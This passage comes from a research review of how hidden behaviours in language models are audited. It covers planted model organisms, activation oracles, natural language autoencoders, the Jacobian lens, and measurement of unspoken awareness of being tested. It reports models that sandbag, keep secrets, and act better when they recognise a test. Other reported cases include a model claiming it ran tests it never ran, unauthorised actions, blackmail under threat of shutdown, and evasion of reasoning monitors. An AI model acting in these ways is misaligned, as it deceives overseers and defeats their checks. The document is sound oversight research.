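- whether a language model can tell its written reasoning from the base model's, where 50 per cent accuracy is guessing
- whether the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary web text reveals the planted behaviour

The last measure matters especially for white-box tools, which may succeed only because they detect an obvious trace that the training left in the activations.

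Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 small published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models kept about 86 per cent of their base model's conversation score but only 47 per cent of its natural reasoning score. Retraining them with a different method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), largely repaired this damage. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation scores recovered most, so a researcher who tested it on the damaged models could have underestimated it.

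They then trained a new set of models with biases in medical reasoning. The three biases were to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and to choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated the 163 models that had acquired their bias properly, and a language model scored the auditor's conclusions from 1 to 5.

Black-box success had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the verbalisation rate, which is the share of biased answers for which the model's written reasoning openly used the bias. This is not surprising, because the auditor could read the same kind of reasoning. It suggests that success in a black-box audit may mainly reflect how openly a model's explanations reveal its bias, so a model with the same bias but less revealing explanations could pass the audit.

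The correlation also doesn't establish a cause. The models came from many training runs, but these covered only three biases, and the auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. If the models with the racial bias also verbalised it most, differences between the biases could explain much of the correlation, and the effective sample size would be closer to three than to 163.

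More realistic models weren't consistently easier or harder to audit. A lens similar to the logit lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better conversation scores (−0.40). All three white-box tools that the auditor tried helped with the racial bias, but steering made the results for the age bias worse.

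These findings make it hard to trust a ranking of tools based on a single training method, and they give researchers a reason to publish the measures above with every model organism. They don't provide a way to correct earlier results.

### From planted behaviours to unplanned ones

Nobody knows whether model organisms are easier or harder to audit than models with problems that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, which found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that develops gradually over ordinary training could be more spread out, so tools that work on AuditBench might miss it.

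Other differences make planted behaviours harder to find than accidental ones. A red team designs its models to be difficult to audit, while most accidental problems arise without any training in concealment. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about its strategy in writing might be easier to catch than theirs, which learned to underperform directly. But such a model might also be harder to catch if it adapted to attempts to draw out its abilities.

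One of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours in test models. During tests of Claude Opus 4, it also found behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. The method therefore works on at least some unplanted behaviours, but nobody can calculate its detection rate for them because the number it missed is unknown.

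Audit results may not carry over from one base model to another. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the objective that Marks and colleagues had given Claude. On the Claude model, Marks and colleagues had used two black-box techniques, which elicited information about the objective in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples. On the Llama model, both rates were nearly zero. The replication also used a simpler training procedure, so the difference may not be due to the base model.

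An SAE was more promising. One of its features became active when the Llama model exploited several of the invented biases, and also when it read the training documents about them. The SAE already existed for the ordinary Llama model, so an auditor wouldn't need to train a new one. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical text. They didn't run a blind game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

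AuditBench includes versions of its models built on Qwen 3 14B, but its main results come only from the Llama versions. Running the same investigation on both sets would directly test whether the ranking of tools depends on the base model.

### What a failed audit shows

How much reassurance an unsuccessful search provides depends on how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden problem before the audit, $s$ the chance that the audit detects it, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a harmless model. If the audit raises no alarm, the remaining probability is

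$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a model has a hidden behaviour is 10 per cent before an audit, and the audit produces no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to 1.5 per cent with the 86.6 per cent detection rate of scaffolded text completion on its easiest class of models. It falls only to 8 per cent with the 22.2 per cent average for the hardest class. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know which class, if any, the model resembles.

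False alarms make a clean audit result less reassuring. If an audit is more likely to flag a harmless model than a harmful one, a model that passes is more likely to be harmful than it seemed before the audit. In the first phase of the sandbagging final, the blue team cleared only one model, and that model was sandbagging.

Repeating an audit is of limited help because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. Using only chat, the AuditBench agent found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but one model's criticism of AI regulation in only one of 16. At that rate, five runs would have a 28 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Somebody would still have to pick the right guess from up to 50, so trying a different tool would be a better use of the time.

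When an audit with a white-box tool fails to find a problem, the activations may still contain a trace of it. The tool may have missed the trace, or the investigator may have seen it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Auditors can claim only that a given procedure found nothing, and report how often that procedure finds planted behaviours in similar models.

If two developers each announce that an audit of their model found no hidden objectives, nobody can tell which result is more reassuring without knowing the audits' detection rates. Numerical scores from automated auditors don't solve this problem. Treutlein and colleagues caution that their scores are only meaningful for comparing models within one audit, because the absolute values depend on an arbitrary mix of prompts. But the training data for AuditBench is public, so each developer could plant the same 14 behaviours in its own model,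 run its usual audit, and report how many of them it found and how often it reported hidden behaviours in an unmodified copy.

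## Tools that turn activations into text, and how their output is checked

Activation oracles, which give an investigator sentences instead of an SAE's list of features, were among the strongest white-box tools in AuditBench. Two tools published in 2026, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, also turn activations into words. The output of all these tools is easy to read but hard to check, because nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare it with.

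### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a copy of a model, fine-tuned to answer questions about the original model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a general-purpose version that works like this:

1. The researcher runs the target model on a prompt and saves the activations for one or more tokens at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle. It gives the layer number, a placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
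3. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds each saved activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

4. The oracle finishes its computation and writes an answer.

The formula rescales each saved activation to the length of the activation it joins, so the same oracle can read vectors from different layers.

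The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's system prompt, such as what tone it required. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and in the rest the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the saved activations. An oracle's training score depends on how well it predicts the known answers, which all come from the text the target was processing. An oracle can therefore do well by reconstructing the text and answering as any reader would, which researchers call text inversion. If an oracle reports that a model is annoyed with a user, it may have read the annoyance in the activations, or it may have recovered a rude message and guessed that the model was annoyed.

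Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on information that the text did not state openly. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. Another test used a Llama model that followed encoded instructions in its prompt and concealed them. The oracle's lead was smaller there, at 59 per cent to 52. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

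The researchers also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food, and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. On the open-weight models, the oracle got about 14 per cent of the facts right, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy. This is evidence against pure text inversion, but the oracle missed most of the facts the models had learned. When asked directly, the models answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly. However, the models' accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no ones.

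On a fourth task, the oracle had to work out what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. It scored 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject, such as risky finance. An existing method scored the same but needed separate tuning for each model.

### AObench and its modest gains

Users complained that these oracles invented details and gave vague answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix both problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) and released AObench, a set of 11 tests. The tests include naming a secret word, predicting whether a model is about to abandon its line of reasoning, and noticing that a question lacks necessary information.

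One test for text inversion takes activations from identical tokens that follow different texts, gives them to the oracle, and checks whether its answers differ. This rules out only the simplest form of inversion, in which the oracle recovers just those tokens. An oracle that reconstructs the earlier text could still pass.

The original training recipe scored 0.244 on AObench after an adjustment for chance. Bauer and colleagues then changed the training:

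- They replaced the questions about system prompts. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but might be answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score to 0.310.
- They used text that the target had written, instead of web pages, for the task of predicting nearby tokens. Alone, this raised the score to 0.274.
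- They gave the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one, and injected the activations more strongly.

All the changes together brought the score to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but say the oracle became much more pleasant to use. Their score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent, and specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. They designed both the recipe and the benchmark, and they caution that the language models judging open-ended answers are noisy. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

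They also found that the choice of metric can hide what an oracle detects. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from those without, with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Repeated sampling helps filter out invented answers. Given a single activation, an oracle named the secret word 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed on it. This left answers to only 19.4 per cent of the questions, but 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. For 1,000 questions, that is about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong without filtering. An auditor who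 can't check each answer would probably prefer the filtered set.

It is still unclear how much oracles depend on text inversion. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and don't consider it strong evidence. But it is the right control, and an oracle that can't outperform the text-trained model adds little to what people can learn by reading the transcript.

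### When training makes an oracle blind

Bersia and Gaintseva found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026) that training an oracle on the suspect model itself can make its answers worse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and then compared oracles trained on different models. The table shows the results for the condition where the effect was clearest.

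| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles tended to miss the specific secret word of the model they were trained on, rather than secret words in general. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

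A probe could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. Removing the effect of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 restored the word to its answers most consistently. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret word because it left a trace in nearly every training activation but never helped to answer a training question.

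The experiment used one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. Still, it gives auditors a reason to train the oracle on a version of the model from before the suspect fine-tuning. But outsiders often can't get that version of a commercial model, and a problem that began in pretraining would be present in every version.

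### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Oracles need questions with known answers, and researchers can rarely write these about anything except the text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training works as follows:

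1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the description.
2. The verbaliser then describes new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

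The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one, and $\bar h$ the average activation. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The first step typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning typically brings it to 0.6–0.8.

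This formula does not require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs that skipped the first step, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. To check the final NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points, and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' meaning.

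### False claims in useful descriptions

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included the name of a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such a mistake can still help the reconstructor, because the name of a Korean chronicle indicates the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, the reconstruction worsened most when the claim was true, but it also worsened more when a false claim was related to the passage than when it was unrelated.

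The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose, so a better reconstruction score does not mean a more truthful description. Claims were true more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Readers can check only claims about the input, by comparing them with the text. They have nothing to compare with a claim about the model itself, such as that it suspects a trick.

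Interventions provide a partial check. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet with "rabbit" when the first line ended in "grab it". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

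This could have worked simply because the edited description contained the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem because its edit didn't name the answer. The system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector, and the model gave odd answers more often with it than with a random vector. The description had therefore apparently captured something that the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through the public API.

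### An audit with and without descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help in a complete investigation. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective devised by Marks and colleagues, which is to exploit invented biases of reward models. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model contained information about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it acted on them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes.

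Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining text, because a simple search usually turned up the relevant documents almost at once. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

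The NLA's training text didn't include the documents about the biases. But the target had been trained on those documents, and both halves of the NLA started as copies of the target, so the NLA may have contained information about the biases from the start. This doesn't make the test unfair, because an auditor of a real model could benefit in the same way. Two other choices probably made the test easier. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of an NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. They also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they found that the older rules undervalued it. The result covers one planted objective in one model, and an auditor facing an unknown problem would not know which layer to choose.

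Computing time is another limitation. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours, while the oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on a newer processor. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

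### Words that an activation makes more likely

The Jacobian lens doesn't use a second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate which words an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text:

1. They take a prompt and calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final-layer activation at that position and at each later one. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
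2. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

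The output is a ranked list of words. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix would give the logit lens. An activation for "France" might make "Paris" likely in one prompt only because that prompt asks for a capital. Averaging over many prompts should largely remove such effects, leaving the words that the activation tends to promote.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens's list of words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens can't produce a detailed but made-up account as a verbaliser can, but its list of words still needs interpretation. For example, "fraud" could mean that a model has noticed fraud or is planning it.

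The lens has no training score that measures its accuracy, so the best evidence for it comes from interventions. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was French and gave the country's old currency as the franc, but it continued the passage in Spanish. So the direction affected what the model reported about the language without controlling which language it wrote.

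The lens's directions account for less than 10 per cent of the activation variance in any layer. The basic version can only identify concepts that form a single token, and the output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. A word's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually look for this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

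Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA for Opus 4.6 to look for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The share of aware responses fell or stayed level when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test.

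These results support comparisons between groups of transcripts, but the percentages themselves mean little. A response is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5 per cent of harmless responses. The NLA can also miss obvious cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in writing, and even tokens next to the model's written statements had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

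To check whether a tool can detect evaluation awareness in a single response, researchers need to know whether the model recognised the test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to mention neither the sign nor the test in its reasoning. How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 per cent of answers. This rose to 94 per cent when the model was told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated, and fell to zero when it was told that it was not.

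Donnelly and colleagues then used probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles to predict the sign from earlier activations. They built every tool on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each tool at the point just before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
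| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these unimpressive figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle using the same four sets of prompts on which they scored them. A version of the lens based on Anthropic's choice of words had a median of only 0.53, and the best result from the Qwen model without oracle training was 0.58. On BBH, the first word of the prompt predicted the sign almost perfectly, so a tool could score well there without detecting awareness. Without BBH, the medians are 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the lens and 0.56 for the oracle.

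The sign is an imperfect answer key, though. It was more common on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that a question looked like a test item (a correlation of 0.42), but slightly less common where Qwen had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). A tool that correctly detected such a suspicion could therefore count as wrong. The study didn't include an NLA, but it shows that three existing tools can't reliably predict whether this model will produce the sign, which is a good reason to doubt their results on individual responses from other models.

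### Repeating the results elsewhere

A tool that works only for the company that invented it is of little use for comparing different companies' models. Oracles have the best record on this point. Karvonen and colleagues trained them for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, and released their code and trained models. Bersia and Gaintseva, who work elsewhere, followed the recipe and got an oracle that recovered secret words very well, so the basic method is reproducible. Work by other groups also revealed the method's weaknesses, though Bauer and colleagues' study is less independent because Karvonen co-wrote it.

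Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open-weight models. Anyone can try these NLAs on the website Neuronpedia. They also report that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a very similar pair of models. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they can't rerun the experiments on Claude, including the audit and the measurements of test awareness.

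Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the Jacobian lens paper. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote a commentary in the same collection as Dehaene and colleagues. It includes an independent replication of only some of the findings, on an open-weight model. Because the replication comes from someone at a rival company and uses a model that Anthropic didn't build, it is better evidence that the lens works generally than another experiment on Claude would be. Donnelly and colleagues built a lens for Qwen and got some signal from it, but the signal depended heavily on which words they looked for.

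### Why two descriptions are not yet comparable

Each NLA is trained on one layer of one model, so a difference between the outputs of two models' NLAs could come from the NLAs rather than the models. For example, given the same prompt, an NLA for one company's model might produce "suspects this is a test" while an NLA for a rival's model produces "a routine coding request". This difference alone doesn't show that only the first model is suspicious.

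On the questions about fictional people, the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent right, while the oracles for the open-weight models got about 14 per cent. Claude may store such facts in a more readable form, or its oracle may be better, since that oracle's training differed in several details. Karvonen and colleagues mention both possibilities but can't separate them.

The NLAs' own scores don't solve the problem. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained the right information. Even for a single model, the descriptions from an NLA at one layer mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA at another layer did not. Oracles are also sensitive to wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their own, rephrasing a question changed the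 scores by up to ten percentage points.

The Jacobian lens leaves fewer choices to the researcher, but it depends on each model's vocabulary. If "sabotage" is one token in the first model and two in the second, the basic lens can list it only for the first.

Using one oracle for both models wouldn't be fair either, because an oracle built from one company's model would probably read that model best. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues, which found that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

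As with audits, developers could plant the same secret words in copies of their own models and report how often their oracles or NLAs find the words. If the rates were equal, comparing the models would be more reasonable, though a secret word may be much easier to read from activations than a suspicion.

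## What developers publish about the internals of their own models

Some developers now use such tools on commercial models before releasing them. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and others in research papers months later. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations without the developer's permission, so nearly all the public white-box evidence about a model such as Claude comes from its developer.

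### White-box evidence in system cards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. To examine the model's internals, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. The investigator read transcripts and looked for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. The ten published patterns include leaving out a caveat that the model seemed to consider important, and taking an unauthorised action while apparently treating the environment as fake.

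In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game in a chat where it couldn't run code. It then claimed to have run tests in which one version won decisively. The NLA's descriptions of the activations at those words suggested that the model was inventing the experiment. A careful reader could tell from the transcript alone that the claim was false. The NLA's descriptions add evidence about whether the model had made an honest mistake, but nobody can check that evidence against the transcript.

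In another example, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and recommended a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions referred several times to a graded exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test of consistency. This fits the earlier descriptions, though the model could have become suspicious only then.

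These examples show what the model sometimes does, but not how often. The investigator worked mostly on transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Those transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model, as did all the activations, so the released version may differ. Anthropic doesn't report a layer or any rates for this analysis. It considers none of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment. Anthropic also reviewed 800 transcripts for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities, but it didn't examine activations in that review.

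OpenAI and Google also report on whether their models recognise tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and that, in some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Signs of awareness could come from a model's writing or its activations, so the first finding isn't white-box evidence by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes monitoring that looks for unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. A model that learns to hide its intentions in its written reasoning would weaken that approach, which is a good reason to want evidence from activations as well.

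For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, evaluation awareness was much higher in this model, and the evidence about its effect on behaviour was mixed. Three companies have now reported high or rising awareness, but they may not have measured the same thing.

### How Anthropic measured unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6

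Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card that covered evaluation awareness. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a detailed account of using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for awareness that the model didn't mention. According to Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLA's descriptions showed signs of awareness in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions during coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never voiced a suspicion in them. The rate was 26 per cent on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent on real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

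The NLA read activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. A language model graded 50 sampled descriptions per transcript, and a transcript counted as positive if at least one description mentioned a test. The hard part was separating descriptions that mentioned a test from those that only described a task's format or subject. For example, "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, but a reference to the format of Indian chemistry exams did not.

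This definition covers both recognising a benchmark problem and suspecting that someone is assessing the model's conduct. On SWE-bench, some descriptions named the benchmark. A model could recognise a familiar problem without suspecting that anyone is assessing its conduct, so the 26 per cent rate may be less relevant to safety than the 16 per cent rate.

To check the grader, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions themselves and agreed with it 97 per cent of the time. That is good agreement on individual descriptions, but even rare errors add up over 50.

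The real conversations provide a better check. Fewer than 1 per cent of them counted as aware, so the grader must have flagged fewer than about one description in 5,000, if its errors were independent. False positives are evidently rare in ordinary chats, but they could be more common on tests, where the text looks more like an exam.

### Checks on the rates

The support for these rates comes from the comparison with ordinary use and from experiments with more realistic prompts and with steering. To make the prompts more realistic, Claude rewrote the user messages in 11 evaluations. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just run the experiment and wanted help with the result. The rate of awareness didn't rise in any of the evaluations, but several of the falls were small enough to be noise. Rewriting also changes the text itself, so an NLA that partly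 reconstructs the text would mention tests less often afterward, even if the model's awareness of being tested hadn't changed.

For the steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and on a matching prompt that didn't. Adding this difference raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This shows that the NLA responds to a representation of being tested. It's weaker evidence that the representation was there before steering, because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads.

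The checks came from the same team and used the same NLA, so they aren't fully independent, but they make it unlikely that the descriptions are unrelated to what the model represents. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports similar evidence from a different tool and another model. It applies the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes more likely, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

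Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in this scenario when unmodified, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. This matters more than the rates for Opus 4.6, because it suggests that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on recognising the test. However, the result concerns one contrived scenario, and switching off directions can also disrupt a model in ways that have nothing to do with tests. The right comparison is with a model that has an equal number of unrelated directions switched off.

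### What another developer would have to hold fixed

Even Anthropic's own figures are hard to compare with each other. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the newer model on 9 November. Three days later, a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), quoted figures from the system card. To produce these figures, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The table also includes a figure for Mythos Preview from *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of that model's assessment.

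| Model | What counted as awareness | Transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Any of 50 descriptions refers to a test | Destructive-action tests | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | Any of 50 descriptions refers to a test | SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Mythos Preview | The model privately considers that it may be in a test | Behavioural audit | About 29% |
| Opus 5 | Awareness affects a choice | Behavioural audit | 32% |
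| Mythos 5.1 | Awareness affects a choice | Behavioural audit | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | Awareness affects a choice | Behavioural audit | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Awareness affects a choice | Behavioural audit | 43% |

The rates in the table rise from 16 to 43 per cent, but the definition and the transcripts changed along the way. The later definition seems stricter because it requires an effect on behaviour, yet the rates under it are higher. The last four rows are easier to compare, but if the investigator used a different NLA for each model, part of the increase could come from better NLAs.

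Evidence from the models' writing, which can be measured without an NLA, supports a real increase in the latest model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

Comparing developers is harder still. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that AI companies often use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same ordinary benchmark. Before OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI or Alibaba could set its own rate of unspoken awareness beside Anthropic's, it would have to hold at least these things fixed:

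- Prompts. Both models need the same tests, with the same system prompts and tools. The comparison with real conversations is difficult to match because companies have different users and can't freely exchange their chats.
- Definition. Mentioning a benchmark, suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion are different things. The developers also need the same grader and the same instructions for it.
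- Number of descriptions. If 1 per cent of descriptions refer to a test, independently of each other, a sample of 50 flags 39 per cent of transcripts and a sample of ten flags only 10 per cent.
- Reading tool. Each NLA should read a comparable layer, have similar training, and detect planted information about equally often.
- Model version. An early snapshot may behave differently from the released model.
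- Sample size. Anthropic's sample of its own coding sessions had 50 transcripts. With a sample of that size, a measured rate of 16 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 8 to 29 per cent.

Developers need less coordination to compare the direction of a change than to compare its size. If two developers rewrote the same test prompts to be more realistic and both found less awareness of being tested, they would learn something useful about the prompts, but they still couldn't tell which model was more suspicious.

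### Flagship models and open-weight models

Outsiders can look for weaknesses in NLAs and the Jacobian lens by trying them on open-weight models. But they can't check the 16 per cent rate for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic hasn't released that model's activations or its NLA.

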